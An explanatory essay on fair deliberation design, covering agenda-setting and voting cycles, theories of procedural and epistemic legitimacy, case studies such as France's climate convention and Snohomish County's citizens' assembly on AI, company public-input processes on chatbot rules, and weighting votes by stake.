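# Fair deliberation design: unequal influence, limited preference data and decisions that hold

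## What a deliberation is and what makes one fair

A deliberation is a discussion in which participants exchange reasons about a question before they decide or advise on it. Juries, parliaments and company boards deliberate. So do citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen or a few hundred residents meet over several days and make recommendations on a public question. In a user deliberation, people who use a product or service, or are affected by it, discuss the rules it should follow. Much of the theory comes from deliberative democracy, a school of political thought that developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen, an early and influential member of the school, who holds that a democratic association justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

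O’Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, describe deliberation as reasoned, open-minded discussion. Participants may hold very different views, but they must listen to opposing arguments, reflect on them and respond seriously. A public hearing at which each lobby reads out a statement and leaves does not meet this standard, nor does a wage negotiation that relies on threats. Aggregation, by contrast, counts people's preferences as they stand. An opinion poll is pure aggregation because respondents never meet or have to defend their answers. Most real processes combine the two, with discussion first and a count afterwards.

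Fairness is harder to secure when people discuss a decision before voting on it. Even if each person has one vote in a secret ballot, the most persuasive person in the room may sway several others during an hour of discussion beforehand. Whoever wrote the briefing papers or chose the question also has influence that the vote count will not show. Stakeholders, meaning the people and organisations that can affect the decision or are affected by it, rarely start with equal influence.

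### From the mandate to the follow-up

Suppose a town council owns an empty plot and wants residents to help decide its use. The council is the convener, the body that starts, pays for and frames the deliberation. It first sets the mandate, which states the question, the options and what the council promises to do with the answer. If the options don't include leaving the plot alone, the residents may never get to choose that.

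The council next sets the voting weights, which are the number of votes or tokens each participant holds. It must decide whether households whose cellars flood when the river rises should get extra votes because they have more at stake than people across town. Once people know who will take part, any argument about weights is also an argument about who wins, so the council should decide before then.

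Everyone who volunteers joins a pool, and the council picks a panel from it to deliberate, usually by sortition, a lottery that in most cases has quotas for population groups such as age bands or districts. The panel then reads the briefing material, questions experts and talks, often in small groups with a moderator.

When the talking ends, the council gathers preferences. It can ask each member to rank all the options, which is practical only when there are few, or it can ask each member a few simpler questions and work from partial answers. An aggregation rule then turns the answers into one collective decision. In the last stage, the follow-up, the council reports what it did with the decision and why. Conveners often neglect this stage. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a recurrent complaint that citizens deliberate and issue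 recommendations, but the institution responds opaquely or not at all.

Some formats skip a stage. A Deliberative Poll surveys a sample of the public and then brings part of it together for a weekend's discussion, but the participants take no vote. They agree on questions for a panel of experts, and the organisers measure their opinions individually. The order of the stages still matters because a later stage can rarely repair an earlier one. For example, counting votes accurately doesn't correct for an unrepresentative panel.

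### Rankings, majorities and the voting cycle

A ranking is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst. A preference profile is the full list of the participants' rankings. Here is a profile for three members of the river panel, with a park as option A, flats as option B and a car park as option C.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A (park) | B (flats) | C (car park) |
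| Ben | B (flats) | C (car park) | A (park) |
| Cleo | C (car park) | A (park) | B (flats) |

One option beats another by pairwise majority when more people rank it above the other than below it, regardless of where they rank the remaining options. Ana and Cleo prefer the park (A) to the flats (B), so A beats B by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer the flats to the car park (C), so B beats C by two to one. Ben and Cleo prefer the car park to the park, so C beats A by two to one. This is called a voting cycle. Each member's ranking is consistent, but every option loses to another, so there is no single option that the majority wants.

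It does let whoever chairs the meeting produce any result by choosing the order of the votes. If the chair puts the park against the flats first and the winner against the car park, the car park wins. If the first vote is flats against car park, the park wins, and if it is car park against park, the flats win. Ana can also change the result by misstating her preference. Under the first of those orders, honest voting gives her the car park, her worst option. If she votes for the flats in the first round instead, the flats beat the park and then the car park, and she gets her second choice.

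Discussion sometimes removes a cycle. If Cleo learns something that makes her rank the flats above the park, the flats beat both rivals and the cycle disappears. But discussion doesn't always have this effect, and a different change of mind could create a cycle where none existed. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem beyond majority voting to every rule that builds a collective ranking from individual ones under a few mild conditions.

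### Five tests

A convener, or someone judging a deliberation afterwards, can put five tests to the process:

- **A fair chance to take part.** The people whom the decision binds or seriously affects have a real prospect of a place on the panel.
- **An equal chance to speak and be heard.** Participants have comparable time, comparable information and a comparable prospect that others will consider what they say.
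- **Justifiable voting weights.** The convener can give everyone, including those with the fewest votes, a reason for the distribution that does not depend on liking the result.
- **Resistance to manipulation.** Participants cannot readily gain a preferred outcome by misreporting, by misleading others or by entering under false identities.
- **Resilience.** The decision would stay the same under changes that ought not to matter, such as a second lottery that drew another equally valid panel.

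The first three come fairly directly from the political scientist Robert Dahl. He began from political equality, the idea that each person's interests deserve equal consideration and that each person has an equal right to say what those interests are. From this he derived five criteria for a democratic process, which O'Flynn and Sood use to assess real deliberations.

The first test is based on Dahl's criterion of inclusion, under which the decision-making body should include all adults subject to its binding decisions. This criterion is harder to apply than it sounds. A Deliberative Poll on school reform in Northern Ireland admitted only parents of school-aged children, which excluded others with a stake in the schools, such as people who would have children in five years' time and other taxpayers.

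The second test draws on two more of his criteria. Effective participation requires adequate and equal opportunities to raise questions and give reasons, and enlightened understanding requires adequate and equal opportunities to discover which choice would serve one's interests. Adequacy and equality are separate requirements, since giving each person thirty seconds to speak is equal but can be inadequate.

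Dahl also asked for voting equality at the decisive stage. The third test is looser, since it leaves room to argue that votes should be proportional to stakes. O'Flynn and Sood would object, because they think a body that draws its participants mostly from stakeholders departs too far from political equality to count as democratic. A convener who departs from equal votes therefore owes people a justification, and should perhaps be wary of calling the process democratic. Dahl's fifth criterion, the citizens' control of the agenda, bears on both the mandate and manipulation because, for some preference profiles, whoever controls the order of votes controls the result, as the river panel shows.

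Dahl's list has no close counterpart to resilience. Cohen and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas offer better precursors. Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) sets out an ideal deliberative procedure for real institutions to imitate. Participants must give reasons for their proposals, and the group accepts or rejects proposals on those reasons alone. Anyone may propose or criticise, and existing wealth or power does not give anyone additional say. The aim is consensus, with majority voting as the fallback. *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), by the philosopher David Estlund, quotes Cohen's standard that an outcome is legitimate if and only if equals, reasoning freely about the alternatives, would agree to it. Habermas imagined an "ideal speech situation" in which the participants are fully informed, have unlimited time and yield only to the force of reasons.

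Both standards compare the decision a group actually reached with the one a hypothetical, better group would reach. The resilience test makes a less ambitious comparison, with the decision of another ordinary panel, which a convener can at least try to assemble or simulate. The criterion of resistance to manipulation also draws on these standards, because bluffing and false identities have no place in a discussion settled only by reasons.

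The five tests can miss power that comes from outside the discussion if one applies them only to the discussion itself. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) quotes, Cohen argues that gross inequalities of power undermine any confidence that joint reasoning will prevail, and that parties that can easily leave are unlikely to accept its discipline. His example is a firm that can move its investment elsewhere at almost no cost while it discusses labour standards. Such a firm may get its way even if it speaks for no longer than anyone else and has only one vote.

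### When two tests conflict

The tests can also conflict. If a panel of 20 is drawn from 1,000 volunteers, each volunteer has a 2 per cent chance of a place. Doubling the panel raises that chance to 4 per cent, a gain on the first test, but halves each member's speaking time. O'Flynn and Sood estimate that 20 people with five hours to discuss several issues get about ten minutes each (plain division would give fifteen), so 40 people in the same room would get about five. Splitting them into two rooms restores the minutes, but each member then hears only half the panel.

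Weinberg regards this tension between scale and depth as the central structural problem of the field, and thinks language models can partly relieve it by sorting thousands of contributions into themes. He also warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views. In his invented example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, and the software puts them in a category called "community impact", so the people who wrote them have arguably not been heard.

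### Is a fair procedure enough?

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) argues that a fair procedure alone does not give a decision authority, by which he means the moral power to require people to act. If he is right, passing all five tests is not enough to make a deliberation's decision deserve obedience. He rejects a popular view he calls fair proceduralism, which holds that because people disagree about what a good decision is, the most anyone can ask is a procedure that treats them fairly. His argument runs as follows.

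1. According to fair proceduralism, a democratic decision has authority because the procedure was fair to the participants, whatever the quality of the decision.
2. A procedure is fair, in the purely procedural sense, if it gives each person an equal chance of changing the outcome.
3. A coin flip does this. Nobody has any chance of changing the outcome, so everybody has the same chance.
4. If fairness were the main source of authority, a coin flip between two laws would therefore bind people as well as a vote on them, and it would be much cheaper.
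5. Nobody accepts this.
6. So the authority of a vote must come partly from something other than fairness.

Estlund suggests that the missing element is a tendency for people's views to be better than random once they have talked. He draws a comparison with jury trials. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is mistaken, but it would not if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty and spare the innocent. He calls this position epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means "about knowledge"). It does not give power to experts. Estlund accepts that someone may well know best, but he argues that reasonable people will dispute who that is, and that being right does not give anyone authority over others.

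The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Estlund defends with the example of hikers deciding whether to cross an island. If they all agreed on the best plan, they would follow it. Failing that, they might agree on an expert, or agree that sending scouts would lead to a sensible choice. They would fall back on a procedure whose only merit is fairness only if none of these options were available. Estlund argues that such a procedure takes no account of any feature of the people involved. Majority rule differs because it responds to how people vote. He considers this responsiveness a virtue, but one that comes from outside procedural fairness.

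The fair proceduralist should contest the second premise. Suppose 90 of 100 residents want the park and 10 want the car park. A coin flip gives both groups the same chance of winning. Many people would call that unfair to the 90 without first asking whether a park is the wiser use of the land. If fairness includes responsiveness to people's interests and reasons, an equal chance of changing the outcome is not enough to make a procedure fair, so the second premise is false and the coin flip is unfair. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Estlund discusses, defends large assemblies for a related reason: airing many citizens' views respects them as thinking people, whether or not it improves the decision. The philosopher Thomas Christiano appeals to equality, holding in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that an equal say realises public equality and that democracy has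 intrinsic value in this sense. Viehoff values equality too but cannot use it against the coin, because *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* grants that flipping coins and drawing lots also uphold political equality.

One of Estlund's answers, in the 1997 essay, is a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip", in which everyone speaks and the group then chooses at random among the options that still have some support. Everyone has had a hearing, yet the result seems to carry little authority, so the plain coin flip must have lacked something besides a hearing. This argument works well against Waldron but less well against the 90 residents, who can complain that the second coin flip also ignores how many of them there are. In the book, Estlund answers them by arguing that anyone who insists outcomes should track what more people want is already judging outcomes by a standard other than the procedure.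 He does not object to that standard, and says the argument should then be over which standards are too controversial to use.

That concession narrows the dispute. Both sides now reject the coin toss and want the decision to respond to what people think, and whether to call this "fairness" is partly a matter of words. They still disagree about whether a decision must also tend to be good. It probably need not when the panel is choosing the colour of park benches. But if the panel votes 90 to 10 to build flats on ground that floods every other winter, it has made a bad mistake even though each resident had an equal say. Estlund's view is hard to reject in cases like that. He is less convincing on how people who disagree about which decisions are good could agree that a procedure tends to produce good ones, and he only conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement would win wider agreement that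 it does so.

The coin toss passes four of the five tests, because nobody has any part in it, any hearing or any weight, and no lie can influence it. It fails only on resilience, since a second toss between two options gives a different answer half the time. A standing rule that the plot must always stay empty would pass the resilience test too. The words "ought not to matter" in the definition of resilience therefore need care. A fresh draw of the lottery should not change the decision, but a good argument that wins over most of the panel should be able to.

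## Setting the question and the mandate

Before a panel first meets, the convener has usually chosen the question, listed the options, picked the experts and decided what to do with the answer. Political scientists call control over these choices agenda-setting power. Its effect is usually hard to measure because nobody knows how the panel would have answered a different question. Control over the order of votes is an exception, since anyone who knows the voters' preferences can work out its effect exactly.

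### The order of the votes

In the river panel's voting cycle, the park (A) beats the flats (B), the flats beat the car park (C) and the car park beats the park. If the panel votes on two options and then on the winner against the third, the chair can therefore make any of the three win by choosing which two go first.

| First vote | Then the winner meets | Result if everyone votes honestly | Result if everyone looks ahead |
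|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, the option the chair holds back from the first vote always wins, because that vote eliminates the only option that could have beaten it.

The last column assumes that the members know the order and can predict the second vote. In the top row, A would lose to C in the second vote, so the first vote is effectively a choice between B and C. Ana therefore votes for the flats, and they win. A chair who wanted the car park and expected honest votes would fail, but one who expects members to look ahead can still choose the winner by setting the order, since each order has a different winner.

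Removing an option can change the outcome just as adding one can. Without the car park, the park wins; without the park, the flats win; and without the flats, the car park wins. So the right to add or remove an option can give someone more influence over the outcome than a vote does.

If one option beats both of the others, it wins whatever the order of the votes. The chair could change the result only by removing that option or adding one that beats it. Such an option may usually exist. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), re-examined the best-known historical examples of voting cycles and argued that almost all of them were mistaken.

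### McKelvey's theorem

Richard McKelvey, an American political scientist, showed in 1976 that a chair can have much more control over the outcome when there are more options. In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control*, he treated each option as a point on a map with at least two dimensions, such as two lines of a budget. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whatever lies closer to it, and the group decides between pairs of options by majority. McKelvey proved that, unless some point loses to no other point, a chair can lead the group from any point to any other in a finite number of votes. With an odd number of voters, such a point exists only if their opinions are symmetrical in an unlikely way.

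Suppose the river panel has settled on a park and must decide how much to spend on trees and on play equipment. In thousands of pounds, Ana wants 40 for trees and 40 for play, Ben wants 100 and 40, and Cleo wants 40 and 100. The chair starts from a sensible compromise of 60 and 60.

| Vote | Current plan (trees, play) | Challenger | Who prefers the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 60 | 79, 79 | Ben and Cleo |
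| 2 | 79, 79 | 79, 2 | Ana and Ben |
| 3 | 79, 2 | 2, 2 | Ana and Cleo |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 137, 137 | Ben and Cleo |

Every challenger wins by two votes to one, yet the panel ends up with a plan that all three members like less than the original. The final plan is nearly five times as far from Ana's favourite as the original was, and more than twice as far from Ben's and Cleo's.

McKelvey's theorem shows what a chair could do under strong assumptions, but it doesn't predict what chairs will do. The chair must know everyone's preferences and be the only person who can make proposals or stop the voting. Voters must pick the plan closer to their own preference each time, without asking where the series of votes is heading. The options must also be finely divisible, so that the chair can always find a suitable next step. A panel that talks between votes would probably notice something odd by the third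 one.

A convener can prevent the wandering by putting each budget line to a separate vote. Two of the three members want 40 for trees and two want 40 for play, so the result is 40 for each, whatever order the amounts come up in. This is Ana's plan, but Ben and Cleo both prefer 60 and 60. Splitting a question into parts is therefore also an agenda decision, even though it looks administrative.

### What the question leaves out

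Most conveners lack the knowledge and patience to arrange votes in this way. They have much more influence through the wording of the question, especially if it assumes that something will go ahead. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in an AI system's development where the people affected could have a say. The first is whether the system should be built for its intended purpose at all, and the training data and objectives come later. A panel that discusses only how a system should behave leaves out that first decision.

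Bachmann and colleagues also want people to decide democratically whose preferences should count for how much at each point, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. They warn that technical arguments could otherwise override what people want. But somebody has to set that council's question as well. The German-speaking region of Belgium stops this regress in practice by having a standing council of citizens, drawn by lot, choose the topics for its citizens' assemblies. This comes closer than most arrangements to Dahl's criterion that citizens should control the agenda.

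### How far a mandate binds

A mandate also sets out what the convener must do once the panel has finished. Under the weakest mandate, consultation, the convener promises only to listen. A stronger mandate requires it to reply in public, with reasons, by a set date. The convener can also promise to put the proposals to a vote in parliament or a referendum, without promising that they will pass. Under a binding mandate, the panel's decision takes effect.

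The best-known scale of this kind is older than most citizens' assemblies. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs:

1. Manipulation
2. Therapy
3. Informing
4. Consultation
5. Placation
6. Partnership
7. Delegated power
8. Citizen control

Arnstein used "manipulation" to mean putting people on powerless committees to win their support, a narrower sense than the word has elsewhere in this subject. She classed the two lowest rungs of her ladder of citizen participation as non-participation and the next three as tokenism, because officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three count as citizen power. An advisory assembly would probably count as placation, one of the tokenism rungs, even if it were promised a reply.

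Critics object that Arnstein's ladder makes the top rung look like the right goal for everyone. Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum, in *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement* (2006), argued that Arnstein's focus on power neglects how people take part and how much involvement different people want. Arnstein acknowledged arguments against community control, including cost and the break-up of public services.

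The objection is stronger for panels drawn by lot. Arnstein was writing about government programmes in poor neighbourhoods, where control would pass to the people who lived with the results. If 20 residents get the final say over the river plot, the other residents lose whatever control they had through the elected council. The ladder is still useful for describing who decides, but not for working out who should.

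### France: a promise "without filter"

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. The convention brought together 150 people, selected by lot, over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. The government set the question, which fixed the target but let the members choose the means: how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice.

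Macron promised to send the convention members' proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. He rejected three of the 149, including a lower motorway speed limit and a levy on dividends, and accepted the rest. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of those. For instance, the members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals.

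Part of the trouble was that "without filter" could mean either that the proposals would be adopted unchanged, as many people understood it, or only that they would all be sent on. A president can't promise adoption by parliament, because he doesn't control its vote. He did have the power to send on all 149 proposals, but he held three back and so broke even the narrower promise.

### Snohomish County: a blank page with edges

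Snohomish County, north of Seattle, promised less when it held a civic assembly, the American name for a citizens' assembly, on local government's use of AI in 2026. The idea of an assembly seems to have come before the topic. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the non-profit programme Civic Genius was looking for places to try the method, and two county councillors, a Republican and a Democrat, suggested AI. The Republican, Nate Nehring, thought it might be a less polarising issue. That is a sensible reason for a first attempt, but if every convener chose topics this way, assemblies would never consider the most divisive questions.

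The council backed the process by three votes to one in July 2025. The National Civic League, Civic Genius's parent organisation, announced in *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* that the question was how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". Civic Genius's director, Jillian Youngblood, told The Herald that members would start with a blank page and could recommend whatever they wanted. However, the question assumed that the county would use AI.

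Several members ran into this. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes one who asked why they were there at all after seeing how many AI tools the county already used. Another, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" and came to accept that this was "completely not an option". She also said that the discussions had helped her understand other people's views, so she may simply have changed her mind, but the wording of the question makes it hard to tell.

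A third member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood's defence was that the assembly had a remit, the specific question on which it was advising the council (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators allowed the proposals into the report as an appendix. This was a reasonable compromise, but the organisers could have avoided the argument by saying beforehand what would happen to ideas outside the remit.

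The members heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from anyone who worked for the county. Nehring had recommended sending IT staff, but the county's Executive, which is separate from the council, kept them away. Its spokeswoman told KNKX that this was to protect the assembly's independence. As a result, the members could not question the employees they were writing rules for.

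The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* put the assembly's size at 40 residents, while the reporters who followed it give 29. Over three weekends the assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, each of which needed 80 per cent support. One proposal, that AI should be a tool for employees and not a way to replace whole departments, failed by one vote, with 79 per cent. Since 23 votes out of 29 is 79 per cent and no number of votes out of 40 gives that figure, 29 is probably the number who voted. Proposals with between 50 and 80 per cent support still went into the report, under the label "broad support".

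Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports in *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* that the council had agreed in advance to receive the proposals and respond to them. The Herald expected the response to cover which proposals the council would adopt, which it wouldn't, and why. The members presented their report on 8 July 2026. Richmond (2026) reported the council's recognition of their work a few days later in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. Jared Mead, the Democratic councillor, told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt all 35 proposals but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away.

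### Companies as conveners

Meta funds Community Forums, where users and other members of the public discuss how the company's products should work. BIT, a behavioural-science consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, designed the third forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and wrote the educational materials. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed proposals under two set themes: how chatbots should offer guidance, and how they should interact with people. Participants widely agreed that chatbots should cite sources and that users should know when they are talking to a chatbot.

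BIT turned the discussions into recommendations for technology companies, but it does not report that Meta promised to adopt or answer them, or that any product changed as a result. BIT reports that participants valued the experience, but it designed the event and sells this kind of work, so that finding needs support from an outside evaluator.

OpenAI has reported a more definite result from a process closer to an opinion poll than to a user deliberation. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it intends. It found that people largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they did not. However, OpenAI had written the document itself, and comparing people's views with an existing text is better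 at finding objections to its rules than at finding rules that nobody has written.

OpenAI presents this as a beginning. Earlier in 2025, after pilot studies of a similar size, it wrote that it wanted to consider "much more broad public input". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continued investment in such methods as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, which is a large aim given that the company can decline any suggestion.

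### Advice or control

*Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. She welcomed the public deliberation experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as building blocks, but objected that the laboratories control the agenda, often exclude key questions and need not follow the public's advice. She also criticised online-only formats, narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can ever be real oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

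Part of the case for advisory processes is practical. Siu (2025) argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* that public deliberation raises insights and questions that a company's own staff miss, and that the usual alternative is a small group deciding behind closed doors. Siu helps run the Stanford laboratory that works on Meta's forums, so she has an interest in their success. Even she thinks voluntary experiments are not enough, and wants policymakers to create incentives for companies to deliberate with the public. Stanford's newer forum on AI agents involves Meta, Microsoft and several other companies, so at least no single company convenes it alone.

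There is also an argument of principle against giving small panels the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they neither chose nor can remove. If a panel only advises an elected council, the council remains answerable for what it does with the advice. On this view, limiting Snohomish County's assembly to an advisory role was a safeguard.

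Lafont's reason for leaving the last word with the convener is much weaker when the convener is a company such as Meta or OpenAI. Residents of Snohomish County who dislike the council's answer can vote against its members, but chatbot users can't remove the people who wrote the chatbot's rules, although they can stop using it. Still, 1,500 people from four countries shouldn't necessarily bind a company with users almost everywhere, since those users didn't choose them either. A company could let an outside body set the question and could commit to answering every proposal publicly. Together, these steps would meet a good part of Chwalisz's objection without requiring the company to give up the final decision.

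### What to publish in advance

A convener should publish its choices before the lottery, while nobody yet knows whom they will favour. For the river plot, the town council would need to state:

- the exact wording of the question, who wrote it, and which answers it rules out, such as leaving the plot alone;
- who may add or remove an option, until when, and what will happen to proposals that fall outside the question;
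- who chooses the experts and writes the briefing material, and whether members can call witnesses of their own, including council staff;
- whether members will vote on whole plans or on separate items, in what order, and how much support a proposal needs;
- which decisions the council can take itself and which belong to someone else, such as a regional planning authority;
- what it will do with each proposal, by what date, and whether it will give reasons for every rejection;
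- who will evaluate the process, and whether that person or body also helped to design it.

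## Weighting votes when stakeholders are unequal

Before the lottery, the town council has to decide how many votes each member of the river panel gets. To give some members more votes than others, it needs a way to compare their claims. Many organisations start with a stakeholder map, a tool from management research that sorts people by how much attention managers are likely to give them.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

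The best-known map comes from Mitchell, Agle and Wood, whose *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* appeared in 1997. They looked for three attributes. Stakeholders have power if they can get the organisation to do what it otherwise wouldn't, for instance through force, money or reputation. Their claim has legitimacy if people generally regard it as proper, and urgency if it matters a great deal to them and cannot wait. The priority managers give a claim, which the theory calls salience, should be low with one attribute, moderate with two and high with all three. Each combination has a name:

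| Stakeholder in the river plot | Attributes | Type | Predicted priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that lends to the council | Power | Dormant | Low |
| Local history society | Legitimacy | Discretionary | Low |
| Man who telephones every morning with a baseless complaint | Urgency | Demanding | Low |
| Regional planning authority | Power, legitimacy | Dominant | Moderate |
| Landowner who threatens to block the access road next week | Power, urgency | Dangerous | Moderate |
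| Households whose cellars flood | Legitimacy, urgency | Dependent | Moderate |
| Water company that must repair its drain under the plot before winter | All three | Definitive | High |

A convener can use such a map to see who might block a decision and who will need help to be heard. The households with flooded cellars have a good claim but no means of pressing it, so the council might pay for an engineer to advise them.

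The map is a poor guide to who deserves a vote, because it is part of a theory about what managers notice. Wood, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) still describe the task as explaining how managers identify stakeholders and assess their salience in their own review of the theory's first two decades, *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years*. A manager has good reason to attend to the landowner, since a blocked road would hold up the work. But if the council turned priority into votes, his threat would earn him as many votes as a flooded household gets. The bank would also get votes just for being powerful, although people often need votes because they lack power. Legitimacy is closer to what the council wants, but the map records only what managers consider legitimate.

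### Equal votes or votes by stake

One vote each is the usual starting point. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that political theorists widely consider the equal weight of each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy, and cites Dahl's moral judgement that all human beings have equal intrinsic worth. Equal votes also spare the council from deciding whose interests are larger.

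In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to how well their life goes, which includes much more than money. Strong feelings alone don't create a stake. On this view, equal votes are right only when people have roughly equal stakes, as they arguably do in a national election. People with no stake would get no vote, so a town, rather than the whole country, should decide what to build beside its river.

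*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example in which equal votes work badly. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one of them, who supports it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, every proposal passes and each person gets the result that matters most to them.

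Christiano argues that people should have equal power because their interests deserve equal consideration. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept his premise but reject the conclusion when stakes differ, because equal power then lets a majority with little to lose impose a great loss on a minority. They add that people govern their own lives more fully if they have more say over what affects them most.

They also have a mathematical argument, which the river panel can illustrate. Suppose the council could score on a common scale how well each option would serve each member. Ana's cellar floods, and a park would soak up the water.

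| Member | A (park) | B (flats) | C (car park) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleo | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 10 |

With one vote each, these members produce the familiar voting cycle. The cycle disappears if each member's weight in a pairwise vote is the difference between their scores for the two options. Ana (8) and Cleo (1) then choose the park over the flats by 9 to Ben's 2. Ana (2) and Ben (1) choose the flats over the car park by 3 to Cleo's 2. Ana's 10 for the park beats Ben's and Cleo's combined 2 for the car park, so the park defeats both rivals. The margins of 7, 1 and 8 equal the differences between the options' total scores, and ranking options by total score can't produce a cycle.

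The general theorem can also favour people who are badly off. The council would first apply a concave function to every score, one that rises more slowly at higher scores, so an extra point counts more for someone with 2 than for someone with 9. The theorem assumes that people vote according to their interests. It also requires new weights for every pair of options, as in Ana's example of 8, 2 and 10. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that this could be tedious and offer the principle as a guideline, without insisting on exact proportions.

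One objection is that a council with such a table could read off the totals and skip the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the council can know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. This is true in some cases. For example, a flood map may show that a new wall will greatly affect twelve households, but not whether they would welcome it. The reply works less well for the full theorem, because anyone who could measure Ana's stake precisely enough to give it 8 points would probably also know that she gains from the park.

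Having expertise is different from having a stake. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he thought they understood the issues better and were more impartial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this. An engineer who understands drainage can persuade the panel with good reasons, but her knowledge gives her no right to represent other people's interests. They do let trustees vote on behalf of people who cannot represent themselves. For children's long-term political interests, they think the whole electorate should act as trustee, so parents would get no extra votes.

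### Measuring a stake

Angell and Huseby note that to set the weights properly, a convener would need to know how many of each person's interests the decision affects, how important each interest is to that person and how far the decision affects it. They accept that an official body might find this very difficult and that collecting the information might intrude on people's privacy. They leave the practical problem aside because they are defending an ideal, but a town council would have to deal with it.

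Asking people how much they have at stake doesn't reliably show how to weight their votes. If residents rate their own stakes from 0 to 10 and the council converts the ratings into votes, someone with a true stake of 3 gains influence by answering 10 and risks nothing. Once most people realize this and answer 10, they have equal votes again, and the few who honestly report lower stakes have less influence than everyone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that weighted majority voting is no easier to manipulate than ordinary majority voting once the weights are set, but residents can still exaggerate their stakes while the council is setting them.

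Public records are harder to exaggerate. The council could give two votes to every household with a recorded flood in the past ten years and one to everybody else. Although this rule is crude and misses stakes that leave no record, such as that of a teenager with nowhere else to meet friends, residents can check it.

Records also tend to favour people who own property. A developer with land next to the plot could document a larger financial stake than any tenant. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that earlier voting systems excluded people without property partly on the grounds that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. They would avoid the problem by basing the measure of stakes on a theory of social justice, which can give the worst-off as much priority as its supporters choose.

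Angell and Huseby object that this scheme would build one theory of justice into the weights before anyone had voted, although people disagree about justice and should settle such disagreements democratically. They argue instead that tenants, walkers and people who care about wildlife also have valid interests, and that having some control over one's life matters more to people who have little. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

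Their objection is serious for a council, which would have to tell residents that their neighbours have more votes because of a theory the residents may not share. Angell and Huseby are less convincing when they add that, under the rival scheme, two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision affects them very differently. In the theorem, a person's weight is the difference between two options for that person, so someone barely affected by the decision would have far less weight than an equally well-off person who is greatly affected.

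The council can often avoid weights by dividing the decision. The flooded households could vote alone on the height of the flood wall, with one vote each, and the whole panel could vote on what to build behind it. This works only if the two parts are separate, and someone still has to decide where one ends and the other begins.

### Voting weight and voting power

A council that chooses unequal weights needs to check how much power they give each voter, because voting power can differ greatly from voting weight. Suppose three residents' associations hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. No association can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, so the association with 2 votes is as powerful as the others. A voter with some weight can also have no power. In an example from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, one voter has a single vote and three others have two each. A majority is four of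 the seven votes, so the single vote can never change the result.

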